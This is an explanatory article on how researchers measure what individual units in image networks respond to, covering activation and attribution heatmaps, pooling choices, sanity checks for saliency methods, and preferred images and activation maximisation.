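# Measuring what individual neurons in image networks respond to

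## Units, activations and heatmaps

An image network is a neural network that takes a picture as input and computes an output, such as a score for each of a thousand kinds of object. It does this through layers of simple computing elements called units. Researchers can read the numbers that each unit produces for a given picture. Some units produce large numbers mainly for pictures that share a property, such as a colour, a texture or a kind of animal. Such a unit is selective for that property, and its selectivity is how well its responses distinguish pictures with the property from pictures without it.

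There are many ways to measure how selective a unit is, and they can give different results. In *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs trained*, Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) applied several measures to the same network and got widely different estimates of its units' selectivity. Part of the difficulty is deciding what counts as one unit and what counts as its response to a picture.

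### What a unit is

Most of the research concerns convolutional networks, whose basic part is the filter, a small block of weights learned in training. The network places the filter over one patch of the image, multiplies each value in the patch by the matching weight and adds up the products. If the total is negative, the network replaces it with zero, a step called the rectified linear unit, or ReLU. It then moves the filter along and repeats the calculation. AlexNet, the 2012 network used in much of the work on selectivity, has 96 filters in its first layer, each covering 11 by 11 pixels and moving four pixels at a time.

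The results of one filter at all positions form a grid, the activation map. A layer with N filters produces a stack of N such grids, and each grid is a channel. The filters of the next layer run over this stack instead of over pixels, so each of them combines all N channels within a small neighbourhood. Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, give the general formula, which for a ReLU network comes to

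c(i, j, o) = max(0, Σ θ(h, w, u, o) · f(r·i + h, r·j + w, u))

Here f is the input stack, θ holds the weights of filter o, and r is the step by which the filter moves. The sum runs over the offsets h and w within the patch and over all input channels u. The output c(i, j, o) is one cell of one activation map.

Researchers usually treat a whole channel as one unit. Each cell of its map is strictly a separate neuron, but all the cells use the same weights, so they detect the same thing at different places. In the last convolutional layer of VGG-16, another standard network, a map has 14 by 14 cells, so counting each cell separately would multiply the number of units by 196 without adding any new filters. This distinction doesn't arise in the last three layers of AlexNet, which are fully connected. Each neuron there takes input from the entire layer below and has no position in the picture.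 Two of these layers have 4,096 neurons each, and the output layer has 1,000, one per class.

A vision transformer, the main alternative to the convolutional network, cuts the picture into square patches, commonly 16 by 16 pixels, and turns each patch into a list of numbers. In every layer, an attention step passes information between patches, and a small fully connected network processes each patch separately, with the same weights for all of them. A unit is usually one hidden neuron of that small network. It has one value per patch, so a 224 by 224 pixel picture yields a 14 by 14 grid, which serves as an activation map just as a channel's grid does. Attention lets a patch draw on the whole picture from the first layer on, so a high value at one patch may depend heavily on other parts of the picture. Deep convolutional layers have a milder form of this problem, because each of their cells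 depends on a large area of the picture.

### From a grid to one number

A grid is awkward to compare across thousands of pictures. Pooling reduces it to a single number, most often the largest value in the grid or the mean of all values. The choice matters more than one might expect. Take an imaginary channel with a map of three by three cells, and three pictures:

| Picture | Activation map, row by row | Maximum | Mean |
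|---|---|---|---|
| Desk lamp at the right edge | 0 0 0 / 0 0 9 / 0 0 0 | 9 | 1 |
| Striped wallpaper | 2 2 2 / 2 2 2 / 2 2 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Chandelier with three bulbs | 0 3 0 / 3 0 3 / 0 0 0 | 3 | 1 |

The desk lamp has the highest maximum, followed by the chandelier, but the wallpaper has the highest mean and the two lamps tie. The unit is the same in both columns. The rankings differ because the maximum picks up a strong response anywhere in the picture, however small the spot, while a weak response over a large area can also raise the mean.

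The mean and the maximum are two points on a scale. Networks have pooling layers that summarise small neighbourhoods of a map, and Springenberg and colleagues write this operation as a p-norm: raise each value to the power p, add up the results, and take the p-th root. With p = 1 this is the plain sum, which ranks pictures as the mean does. As p grows, the largest value dominates, and in the limit only the maximum remains. For the three maps above, p = 2 gives 9 for the desk lamp, 6 for the wallpaper and about 5.2 for the chandelier, an order that neither the mean nor the maximum produces. A statement that a unit "responds most to lamps" is therefore incomplete without the pooling method.

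With one number per picture, a researcher can run a large collection of pictures, called the probing dataset, through the network and record a unit's response to each. Gale and colleagues used ImageNet, a set of about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes, and kept the 721,536 that AlexNet classified correctly. This sample is large, but the choice of probing dataset always affects what researchers can find. They cannot identify a lamp unit using a dataset without lamps, and discarding the misclassified photographs removes some of the cases in which a unit may have responded to the wrong thing.

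### Two kinds of heatmap

A heatmap shows the position of the response, which pooling discards. The term covers any picture that marks which regions of one image matter for a unit or an output of the network. Two quite different calculations produce heatmaps, and the results can look alike.

One kind of heatmap is the unit's own activation map, enlarged to the size of the image and laid over it. For the desk lamp above, it would show one bright patch at the right edge. It shows where the unit was active, but not how that activity affected the rest of the network.

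The other is the attribution map, also known as a saliency map. It starts from a chosen target, usually the score for a class, and works backwards to estimate how much each part of the image contributed. The main methods differ in how they go back:

- The plain gradient, which Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, applied to class scores, measures how strongly the score would change if one pixel changed slightly; the map shows the absolute size of that derivative, taking the largest of the three colour channels at each pixel.
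- Guided backpropagation, from Springenberg and colleagues, sends the same kind of signal back but deletes it at every ReLU where either the forward input or the returning signal is negative, which leaves cleaner outlines.
- Grad-CAM, from Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, gives each channel of a late layer a weight, adds up the weighted activation maps and sets negative totals to zero.
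- Relevance methods divide the output score among the elements of the layer below according to their contributions, and repeat this layer by layer until every pixel holds a share.

Grad-CAM deserves a closer look because it is built out of activation maps and so invites confusion with them. The weight of channel k for class c is the gradient of the class score with respect to that channel's map, averaged over all positions:

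α(k, c) = (1/Z) Σ ∂y(c) / ∂A(i, j, k)

where y(c) is the score, A is the stack of maps and Z is the number of cells in a map. The heatmap is then max(0, Σ α(k, c) · A(k)), summed over all channels. Suppose the imaginary channel has a weight of 0.5 for the class "lamp" and −0.2 for the class "curtain". In the desk-lamp picture its bright cell adds 4.5 to the lamp heatmap and takes 1.8 away from the curtain heatmap. The unit's activity is the same in both cases. A Grad-CAM picture for a class thus mixes every channel of the layer, and a channel can be very active and still leave no mark on it.

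A heatmap can also be computed for a hidden unit. Springenberg and colleagues traced single neurons back to the image, and Selvaraju and colleagues note that Grad-CAM works for any activation in the network, although they use it to explain decisions. Some methods' maps change more with the target than others. On a photograph of a cat and a dog, Selvaraju and colleagues found that guided backpropagation gave almost the same map for either animal, whereas Grad-CAM highlighted the cat for one class and the dog for the other, on a coarse 14 by 14 grid.

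Either way, the result belongs to one image, and some attribution maps hardly depend on what the network has learned.

### Selectivity before neural networks

The practice of characterising a network one unit at a time predates image networks. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, take the word "selectivity" directly from neuroscience, where it describes the responses of living cells.

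In the best-known case, from 1958, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel discovered by accident what a cell in a cat's visual cortex responded to. They had spent hours recording from the cell while showing it light and dark spots, to no effect. *The life of the cortical column*, a history of this research, quotes Hubel as saying that the cell "went off like a machine gun" as they inserted a glass slide with a black dot on it. Hubel later explained that the cell was responding to the faint straight shadow that the edge of the slide cast on the retina, a line at a particular angle, and not to the dot.

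Hubel and Wiesel followed with a systematic study, *Receptive Fields, Binocular Interaction and Functional Architecture in the Cat's Visual Cortex* (1962). They projected patterns of light onto a screen in front of anaesthetised cats and recorded from 303 cells. For each cell they mapped the receptive field, the region of the retina where light can influence the cell's firing. They classed 233 cells as "simple". These had distinct excitatory and inhibitory areas side by side, and a map of the areas roughly predicted the response to other shapes. Many simple cells responded best to a narrow slit of light, and turning the slit by more than 5 to 10 degrees usually weakened the response greatly or abolished it. They classed the other 70 cells as "complex". One of these responded to a horizontal slit almost anywhere in its receptive field.

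Gale and colleagues note that a convolutional filter repeated across the image resembles a set of simple cells tuned to the same orientation at different places, and that max pooling resembles a complex cell whose response follows the most active of them. Researchers have also applied neuroscience's method of measuring selectivity to these networks. According to He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024), neuroscientists measure selectivity by looking for the set of features that raise or suppress a component's response or, for a continuous feature such as orientation, by plotting the response against the feature as a tuning curve.

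It is harder to say what a selective cell represents. In 1972 the physiologist Horace Barlow proposed a "neuron doctrine" for perception, in which the activity of a fairly small number of highly selective neurons underlies what an animal perceives at any moment, and each of these neurons corresponds to a meaningful pattern in the world. Taken to its extreme, this suggests that each thing has its own cell. Neuroscientists already jokingly called such a cell a "grandmother cell". Barwich (2019), in *The Value of Failure in Science*, traces the term to a 1969 lecture in which Jerome Lettvin told of a fictional surgeon who removed a patient's memory of his mother by cutting out the right neurons, and then turned to grandmothers. The term stuck, but Barwich shows that nobody settled whether such a cell should respond to one's own grandmother or to any grandmother, or whether it should respond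 to her voice as well as her face.

The more careful form of the dispute is about codes. In a localist code a single unit stands for a single thing, and one can interpret its activity on its own. *The Theory of Localist Representation and of a Purely Abstract Cognitive System*, which favours the localist side, gives the usual two marks of the alternative, a distributed code: a pattern over several units represents each concept, and each unit takes part in representing more than one concept. Three units are enough to show the difference. If lamp, dog and car correspond to the patterns 100, 010 and 001, the first unit alone tells you whether there is a lamp. If they correspond to 110, 011 and 101, the first unit is active for lamps and for cars, and you need a second unit to know which. (Networks may go further and represent more features than they have units, an arrangement called superposition.)

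The evidence from brains has not ended the argument. In *An extension of the localist representation theory*, Roy (2013), who believes that grandmother cells are common, counts Barlow and the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers on his side and lists Rodrigo Quian Quiroga among the opponents. Yet Quian Quiroga's team reported the most famous candidate, a human neuron that responded to pictures of the actress Halle Berry and to her written name, and a paper by He and colleagues cites it as a grandmother neuron that researchers have found. The same recording can support both readings because an experimenter has time to show a patient only a limited number of pictures, and a cell that ignores all the others in the session might still respond to something that wasn't shown. Researchers can record every unit of an artificial network on every training image, which greatly eases this constraint and is one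 reason the dispute has moved to these networks.

### Where, what and whether it matters

Saying that a network has a lamp unit could mean that the unit was active over the lamp in a particular photograph, that it responds to lamps in general, or that the network relies on it to recognise lamps. These claims need different evidence, but people often infer one from another.

An activation map is enough to support the claim about a particular photograph. In the desk-lamp picture, the value 9 is at the right edge, where the lamp is, and an attribution map for the unit can also show which pixels produced that value. Testing the general claim requires the unit's responses to many pictures with lamps and many without, because the same bright patch would appear if the unit responded to shiny metal or to any bright round shape.

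To test whether a network relies on a unit, one has to interfere with the unit and see how the output changes, because recording alone does not establish cause. The simplest way is ablation, which usually means setting the unit to zero; He and colleagues also list replacing its value with an average over many inputs or with the value from a different input. A highly selective unit may prove dispensable because others carry the same information, and a unit with no identifiable preference may contribute to many decisions. Leavitt and Morcos object to the assumption that a neuron with a recognisable preference must be responsible for a well-defined part of what the network does. One of their examples is a neuron in a language network that became well known because its activity tracked whether a review was positive or negative. When other researchers switched it off, the network's ability to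 detect sentiment hardly changed.

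## Why one heatmap cannot settle what a unit responds to

When a heatmap shows a bright patch over a dog's head, it is natural to conclude that the unit detects dogs. That doesn't follow, however accurate the heatmap is. The argument has three premises:

- Selectivity concerns a unit's responses to many pictures.
- A heatmap describes the unit's response to one picture.
- Units that respond quite differently to other pictures can have the same heatmap for this one.

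If all three hold, researchers can use a heatmap to form hypotheses about what a unit is selective for, but not to choose between them. Philosophers of science call this underdetermination, meaning that the evidence fits several incompatible hypotheses equally well.

### The dog on the lawn

Suppose a researcher lays a unit's activation map over a photograph of a dog on a lawn, lying so that it faces the camera and its head hides most of its body. The map is bright over the head and dark over the grass. At least four descriptions of the unit fit this result. It may respond to dogs, to fur, to dark round eyes, or to two unrelated things, such as dog heads and the fronts of cars. A response to the eyes can produce a bright patch much larger than the eyes themselves, because each cell of the map depends on a large area of the picture.

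Other pictures separate the four descriptions. In the table, "yes" means that the description predicts a strong response.

| Picture | Dogs | Fur | Dark round eyes | Dog heads and car fronts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The dog on the lawn | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| A dog from behind, its head out of view | yes | yes | no | no |
| A rabbit facing the camera | no | yes | yes | no |
| A car from the front | no | no | no | yes |

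The dog from behind and the rabbit are enough to distinguish the descriptions, since each description implies a different pair of responses. But a unit that responds to dog heads and car fronts would be inactive for both pictures, and so would a unit that responds only to dog heads. Only the car distinguishes those two units, and a researcher who has just been looking at a dog has no particular reason to try a car. A large probing dataset helps because it contains pictures that nobody would have thought of testing. In practice, researchers would also need several pictures of each kind, since responses vary by degree and a fur unit might fail to respond to a single rabbit picture because of poor light.

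### How well the premises hold

The premise about selectivity is a matter of definition, but one picture does contain some of the variety that the definition asks for. An activation map lets one compare the responses to different patches, and the dark grass is real evidence against a unit for lawns. The trouble is that the comparison covers only what happened to be in front of the camera. (Some of the dataset measures in later sections use activation maps from thousands of pictures as their raw data.)

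The premise that a heatmap describes one picture needs a small qualification, because some attribution methods bring in other inputs. Integrated Gradients compares the picture x with a baseline x₀, often a black image. It credits pixel j with

(xⱼ − x₀ⱼ) · (average of ∂f/∂xⱼ along the straight line from x₀ to x)

where f is the output that one wants to explain. SHAP, another common method, usually takes the training data as its baseline. In both cases the extra inputs serve to explain the response to the one picture. They do not reveal how the unit responds to rabbits.

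Evidence from real networks supports the remaining premise, that different units can share a heatmap. In *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) examined four channels in a late layer of VGG-16 that all respond to buttons. On a photograph of a remote control, the four activation maps partly overlap. Across many pictures, though, the channels differ. Two favour round buttons and count towards "remote control" and against "laptop". A third favours the layout of a computer keyboard and counts towards "laptop" and against "remote control". The fourth matters little for either class but a good deal for "typewriter keyboard".

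*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves this limit for attribution maps, and a made-up example shows the idea. Suppose two units depend only on the brightness x of a single pixel, from 0 for black to 1 for white. Unit A's response is x. Unit B's response is 2x up to x = 0.4 and 1.2 − x above that. Both responses are 0 at x = 0 and 0.6 at x = 0.6, so at x = 0.6 Integrated Gradients with a black baseline credits the pixel with 0.6 for both units. Yet brightening the pixel slightly from there raises A's response and lowers B's.

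The general theorem has conditions on the method, the baseline and the functions:

- The attribution method is complete, which means that the attributions add up to the response to the picture minus the average response to the baseline. It is also linear: if the function is a sum of separate functions of single features, each feature's attribution depends only on its own part. Integrated Gradients and SHAP have both properties.
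- The baseline lies at least partly outside the neighbourhood of the picture that one is asking about, as a black image normally does.
- The class of possible functions is rich enough to include functions that behave in any of the ways under consideration near the picture and continue in two straight pieces elsewhere. ReLU networks of moderate size meet this condition.

Under these conditions, for any behaviour near the picture and any attribution value, some function in the class has both. Suppose someone uses the attribution alone to decide between two behaviours, such as "rises with this pixel" and "falls with it". The sensitivity and specificity of their rule are its chances of identifying each behaviour correctly, each taken for the function where that chance is lowest. For any rule, the two add up to at most 1, which is no better than random guessing.

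The theorem does not cover the plain gradient, because the gradient is not complete. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient reliably shows whether a function is sensitive to a sufficiently small change in a feature. It distinguishes the two imaginary units, since their slopes at 0.6 are 1 and −1. But the slope at the dog picture does not constrain a unit's response to a picture as far away as the rabbit, and selectivity is mostly about pictures that far apart.

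A worst-case theorem also leaves open whether networks trained on real data do better. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this by training ten convolutional networks on each of three sets of small images. They used attributions to predict whether brightening a pixel would raise the output, and whether the output depended noticeably on that pixel. All five methods they tried, including the plain gradient, performed close to chance on these images. The test is severe because people read heatmaps by region, not pixel by pixel, so the results cast more doubt on a heatmap's fine detail than on a broad patch over a dog's head.

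*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of strongly correlated features by importance can be faithful, stable and complete at once, because equally good models can rely on such features to different degrees. The proof was checked with the program Lean. The paper's worked examples are decision-tree ensembles and a form of linear regression, not image networks. But neighbouring pixels are also strongly correlated, so the result is another reason not to read much into which of two adjacent pixels is brighter in a heatmap.

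### More pictures, altered pictures and reference pictures

If a unit responds to dogs but not rabbits across a hundred photographs, that is evidence about its selectivity. The evidence comes from comparing the photographs, which then serve as a probing dataset, so it matters how they were chosen. Leavitt and Morcos warn that inspecting pictures by eye invites cherry-picking, deliberate or not, and can work like an inkblot test in which researchers find what they expected. A hundred photographs of dogs would also fail to reveal the unit's response to car fronts. In addition, software often rescales each heatmap to a fixed range for display, which removes the differences in response strength needed to compare pictures and can make a weak response look as bright as a strong one.

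A researcher can also alter the picture. If covering the dog's eyes abolishes the response and covering an equal area of fur doesn't, the eyes become a much better candidate for what the unit responds to. This is stronger evidence than a heatmap because the researcher has changed something and observed the effect. But it depends on new inputs. The researcher has to record the unit's response to each altered photograph, and together these photographs form a small dataset centred on one scene.

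Bilodeau and colleagues recommend this kind of repeated querying and calculate how much of it one needs. Suppose that ε is the smallest change in output that counts, δ is the range over which one varies the feature, and L is the fastest rate at which the output can change. Then n randomly chosen queries never raise a false alarm, and they detect a real dependence with a probability of at least

1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

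If 2ε/(Lδ) is 0.1, for example, 22 queries give a 90% chance of detection. The number of queries needed rises steeply when several features vary together. For a ten-pixel watermark, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that a sensitivity above 90% requires roughly 20,000 queries.

Altering a picture also has limits, since covering parts of a dog cannot reveal that the unit responds to car fronts too. A grey square over the dog's eyes makes the picture unlike anything in the training data, so the response may fall because of the square rather than because the eyes are hidden. Even for one picture, there may be several answers to which parts matter, so *One Explanation is Not Enough* (2020) replaces the single map with a graph of alternative sets of image patches.

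The most developed reply is Concept Relevance Propagation, the method that Achtibat and colleagues introduced. It builds on layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), the best known of the relevance methods, whose rule for passing relevance down one layer is

R(i←j) = z(i,j) / z(j) · R(j)

Here R(j) is the relevance of a unit j, z(i,j) is what the lower unit i contributed to j's input, and z(j) is the sum of these contributions. If j has a relevance of 6 and two lower units contributed 2 and 1, they receive relevances of 4 and 2. Concept Relevance Propagation adds a filter that sets the relevance of every channel but one to zero at a chosen layer, then continues propagating relevance down to the pixels. The resulting heatmap covers only the part of the decision that passed through that channel.

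On a photograph of a northern flicker, a kind of woodpecker, an ordinary attribution map highlights the head. Maps for individual channels are more detailed. One channel picks out the eye, another the red stripe, and two more the dotted plumage of the body. But Achtibat and colleagues state that such maps show where a channel's evidence is in the image, not what the channel responds to. To find that out, they rank the pictures in a dataset by how relevant the channel was to a given prediction, and show the top eight or twelve, masked down to the relevant parts. They named one channel "black eyes" based on what they call their subjective understanding of these reference pictures.

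Achtibat and colleagues give an example in which looking at more images changes the interpretation of a channel. In a photograph of a safe, the attribution map highlighted a horizontal band containing a watermark, and channel 361 was one of several channels responsible. From this picture alone, the channel looks like a watermark detector. They then searched for other pictures in which it was relevant and found more faint watermarks, in classes such as "whistle", "mop" and "can opener", but also pumas, where the channel responded to the whiskers, and spiderwebs, where it responded to the threads. "Thin pale lines" therefore describes the channel better than "watermarks", and removing it to stop the network from exploiting watermarks might harm the network's recognition of pumas.

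### When a heatmap misrepresents its own picture

So far we have assumed that the heatmap is accurate for the one picture it describes. Leavitt and Morcos separate two assumptions that researchers often leave untested, that an example is representative and that the method reflects what the network is doing. In their example, a heatmap highlights a cat's ears, and a reader concludes that the network uses ears to identify cats. That conclusion is justified only if both assumptions hold. The second can fail for an attribution map, but not for an activation map, which only displays numbers that the network computed.

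*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) describes two tests of whether an attribution map depends on what the network has learned. The first replaces the trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, until no learned weights remain. The second trains a network to memorise shuffled labels for the training pictures. In both tests, a map that explains the trained network should change a great deal.

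The plain gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed when the network's weights were randomised. Guided backpropagation maps hardly changed, however many layers were randomised, and neither did those from guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the two methods' maps together. This fits what Selvaraju and colleagues found with the cat and the dog. With the top layers randomised, the signs of the values in the Integrated Gradients map no longer agreed with the original, but a bird in the picture remained visible even after many more layers were randomised.

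As a control, Adebayo and colleagues ran an edge detector, a simple image filter that involves no network. Its output looked strikingly like some of the attribution maps. They traced the similarity to the structure of convolutional networks by analyzing a one-layer example, which applies a single 3 by 3 filter and a ReLU and sums the outputs. The gradient at each pixel is the sum of the filter weights that connect it to active ReLUs. In a uniform area, the pattern of active ReLUs is the same around every pixel, so the gradient is constant. At an edge, the pattern changes and so does the gradient. The gradient map will therefore outline objects even when the filter is untrained, and the outline of a dog looks to people like a sensible explanation for the label "dog".

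Later work has weakened the test. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that one object fills the centre of a typical test picture. The map for a random network may highlight that object because there is nothing else to highlight, and the map for a trained network may highlight it because it is the right answer. The maps then agree for reasons unrelated to the method. Yona and Greenfeld therefore put two objects side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name only the one that belonged to a certain group. Guided backpropagation then highlighted only the espresso for the trained network but both objects for a random one, so it passed the test. Their evidence is mostly example maps. They still accept that a method that ignores the network cannot explain it.

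Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object to the scoring as well. A common measure of likeness between two maps A and B is structural similarity, which contains the factor

(2σ(AB) + C) / (σ²(A) + σ²(B) + C)

where σ(AB) is the covariance of the maps within a small patch, σ² is the variance of each, and C is a constant. Two maps of pure noise have a covariance of about zero, so their similarity is close to the minimum, and the test counts low similarity as success. A method that produced random speckle would pass with top marks. The choice of measure affects real methods too: by structural similarity, Adebayo and colleagues' own results put Grad-CAM at the high end together with guided backpropagation.

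Binder and colleagues add that maps made before and after randomisation should look somewhat alike when the lower layers keep their trained weights. If those layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, no higher layer can, and an accurate map will leave the lake dark both times. This argument is weaker once the randomisation reaches the lowest layers, where Adebayo and colleagues still found guided backpropagation's maps unchanged. Binder and colleagues also tested how well each method predicted the effect of blurring parts of the picture, and guided backpropagation and LRP clearly beat the plain gradient. On balance, a method that fails the randomisation test is suspect, although the choice of task might explain the failure, and passing shows little more than that the map is not constant.

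Researchers still use the test, sometimes without that caution. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies it to a transformer designed to be interpretable, finds low similarity after randomisation, and infers that the highlighted regions are what the model sees. That inference is too strong, because noise would also give low similarity. *GNN-VIEW* (2026), which studies a weather and climate model, has a better design. It compares the trained network's maps with those of randomised networks, compares both with the input, and compares the randomised networks' maps with each other. The comparison with the input can expose a method that mainly redraws the input, as an edge detector does.

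In *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) showed that a heatmap can also change when the network's outputs do not. They took a network that recognises handwritten digits and built a second one for the same images with every pixel value lowered by 1. They adjusted only the constants that the first layer adds, so that the two networks give identical outputs for corresponding images. For example, a neuron with a weight of 2, an input of 0.5 and a constant of 0 has a sum of 1. After the shift, the input is −0.5 and the constant is 2, so the sum is still 1. But a method that multiplies the gradient by the input gives the pixel a score of 2 · 0.5 = 1 in the first network and 2 · (−0.5) = −1 in the second.

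LRP and Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zeros failed in the same way. Integrated Gradients with a black image as its baseline passed, because the shift also applies to the black baseline. It failed when Kindermans and colleagues instead shifted the pixels by a checkerboard pattern, which then appeared in the heatmap of a digit. The plain gradient and guided backpropagation passed the test with the uniform shift. But guided backpropagation does badly on the test with random weights, so a method that passes one such test may fail another.

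### Whether heatmaps help people predict a network

If heatmaps convey what a network responds to, seeing them should help people predict its behaviour on new pictures. Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?*, using a network that answers questions about pictures. In one task, online workers practised on 50 pictures, then had to guess the network's exact answer to a question for 50 new ones. Workers who got no feedback during practice were right 21% of the time, while those who were shown the network's actual answer after each practice picture reached 51%. Always guessing the network's most common answer to each question would have scored 31%, so the workers with feedback had learned more than which answers were most common. Adding Grad-CAM maps, or maps of the network's attention, made no significant difference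 with or without feedback. Seeing responses to many inputs did help, as we would expect from the argument about selectivity, although the study tested a whole network rather than a single unit.

Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020) found, in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, that saliency maps slightly improved people's predictions of a network's output. Their 64 participants saw twelve example pictures and the network's results on them, then predicted whether it would recognise a cat or a horse in a new, similar picture. Participants who also saw LRP maps for the examples were right 60.7% of the time, compared with 55.1% for the others (p = 0.045). Both groups did worse than chance on pictures that the network got wrong.

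The maps also changed what people paid attention to. When participants had seen maps, 84% of the features they named as important were things one can point to, such as legs or ears, compared with 55% when they had not. Alqaraawi and colleagues note that properties such as contrast or lighting have no location, so a heatmap will not normally highlight them even if the network depends on them. They recommend adding a measure of how sensitive the network is to a feature in general. The study covered two kinds of animal, one network and one heatmap method, which limits how far the figures generalize.

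Reference pictures seem to help more. Achtibat and colleagues trained one network to rely on a black border around the image and another to ignore it, then asked groups of 25 people to judge from explanations whether the border had mattered. With channel maps and reference pictures together, people recognised the border's influence in 89% of cases and correctly ruled it out in 73%. The figures were 75% and 53% with Grad-CAM, and 54% and 50% with Integrated Gradients. The Integrated Gradients group did little better than chance but was the most confident in its answers. The study doesn't separate the effect of the channel maps from that of the reference pictures.

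### What a heatmap does establish

An activation map shows the values a channel had at each position for one picture. A plain gradient, correctly computed, shows the effect of very small changes to that picture. Neither depends on a theory of what the unit is for. Heatmaps are also a good source of ideas. The map of the safe led Achtibat and colleagues to the watermarks in other classes. Leavitt and Morcos also accept that a method can supply the intuition behind a hypothesis, as long as someone then tests the hypothesis by other means.

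A single picture can also refute a general claim about a unit, even though it cannot establish one. One strong response to a car disproves the claim that a unit responds only to dogs. But a photograph of a car may also show a dog on the back seat, and the pooled response would be high whether the unit responded to the car or the dog. The heatmap shows whether the strong activation is over the radiator or over the rear window, where the dog is visible.

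## Preferred images and tuning to colour or curves

Once a researcher has recorded a unit's response to every picture in a probing dataset, the easiest next step is to sort the pictures by response and look at the highest-ranked ones. These are the unit's preferred images, and they show what excites it most. Tuning is how the unit's response changes over the whole range of a property, including values that excite it only slightly or not at all.

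Two units can share a preference and still differ in their tuning. Suppose someone shows a striped pattern to three imaginary units, first upright and then turned in steps of 30 degrees:

| Turned from upright by | 0° | 30° | 60° | 90° | 120° | 150° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit A | 10 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Unit B | 10 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Unit C | 10 | 1 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 1 |

Upright stripes are the preferred image of all three units. But unit B responds to stripes at nearly any angle, and unit C responds to level stripes almost as strongly as to upright ones. Each row of the table is a tuning curve. *Retinal processing of natural scenes* (2025) gives the usual interpretation of such curves, which is that a flat curve means the response carries no information about the property, and a peak at some value means the neuron is selective for that value. Unit B's curve is almost flat,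 so its preference for upright stripes tells us very little.

### Finding preferred images

Ranking a dataset's images by how strongly they excite a unit is simple, and it yields real pictures of the kind the network normally processes. But features in photographs tend to occur together. If a unit's preferred images all show clocks, the unit may respond to clocks, numerals or round outlines. Contrast can also distort the ranking, since a sharp, bright picture may excite many units more than a dull one with the same content.

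*Letting the neural code speak* (2026) studies neurons in the visual cortex of monkeys by running 1.2 million ImageNet pictures through a "digital twin", a model that predicts each neuron's response. Before ranking the pictures, it scales their contrast to give them all the same overall strength within the neuron's receptive field, so that differences in response reflect content. It also keeps the pictures at the bottom of the ranking, because many of these neurons are fairly active at rest and some features suppress them. Karantzas and Franke (2026) report a similar pattern in mice, where a neuron's activity rose roughly in a straight line from its non-preferred to its preferred features. They describe the older view of a neuron as a feature detector that stays mostly silent until its preferred pattern appears.

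In a ReLU network, thousands of images give a unit the same lowest response, zero. Finding out what suppresses the unit therefore requires measuring its pre-activation, the total before the ReLU.

The alternative to ranking is to make a picture for the unit. This is activation maximisation, also known as feature visualization. As Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, explain, one starts from random noise and uses derivatives to change the picture step by step towards a stronger response. Each step is

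x ← x + η · ∂a/∂x

where x is the picture, a is the unit's response and η is a small step size. The method usually also needs a penalty that keeps the picture within bounds. Simonyan and colleagues used one of the simplest, which amounts to maximising a(x) − λ‖x‖², where λ sets how heavily large pixel values count against the picture. For a unit that only computes a weighted sum, a = w · x, the best picture is then w/(2λ), an image of the unit's own weights. Deeper units have no such formula, and the search may end at different pictures from different starting points.

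Activation maximisation can separate things that always occur together in photographs. If a unit responds only to the round outline of a clock, the generated image need not include numerals. But the image is an extreme case and may be unlike anything the unit normally responds to. The machine-learning researcher Ferenc Huszár gave the example of a unit that responds to random noise and whose "optimal" image is a plain grey square.

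It's easy to build a unit of this kind. Suppose its input is a picture of 10,000 pixels, each written as its deviation from mid-grey, and its response is max(0, 6,000 − S/2), where S is the sum of the squared deviations. In noise pictures the deviations are random, with a standard deviation of 1, and in photographs they are typically twice as large. For noise, S is nearly always within a few hundred of 10,000, so the response is about 1,000. For photographs, S is about 40,000 and the response is 0, so the unit separates noise from photographs. Activation maximisation reduces S to zero, which gives a uniform grey square and a response of 6,000. The grey square does excite this unit most, but it is far from every picture in the dataset, so it is a poor guide to how the unit responds to those pictures.

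A single optimised picture also can't show which changes to an image a unit ignores. *Diverse feature visualizations reveal invariances in early layers of deep neural networks* (2018) searches for a batch of pictures that all excite the unit strongly but differ from each other as much as possible. In VGG-19, a close relative of VGG-16, this method revealed units in early layers with almost perfect phase invariance, meaning they respond almost equally to a striped texture wherever its light and dark stripes fall. Researchers have also tested whether people can predict a unit's responses from its preferred images.

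### The neuron feature

Looking at preferred images one unit at a time is slow, and two people may describe the same images differently. In *Understanding Trained CNNs by Indexing Neuron Selectivity*, Rafegas, Vanrell and colleagues (2017) turned these images into numbers. They ran about 1.2 million ImageNet photographs through VGG-M, a network with five convolutional layers of 96, 256, 512, 512 and 512 units.

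For each unit they collected up to 100 of the image crops that activated it most, leaving out any that produced less than 70% of its maximum response. A crop is the part of the photograph that can influence the unit at one position. In the first layer it measures 7 by 7 pixels, and in the fifth 139 by 139. They then averaged the crops into a single picture, the neuron feature:

NF = (1/N) Σ w(j) · I(j)

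Here I(j) is the j-th crop, N is the number of crops, and w(j) is the response to that crop divided by the unit's maximum response. Crops with responses of 10, 9 and 8 get weights of 1, 0.9 and 0.8. The neuron feature preserves what the crops have in common at the same position. If all three crops are red at the centre but their corners are green, blue and orange, the neuron feature is red at the centre and a dull brownish grey at the corners.

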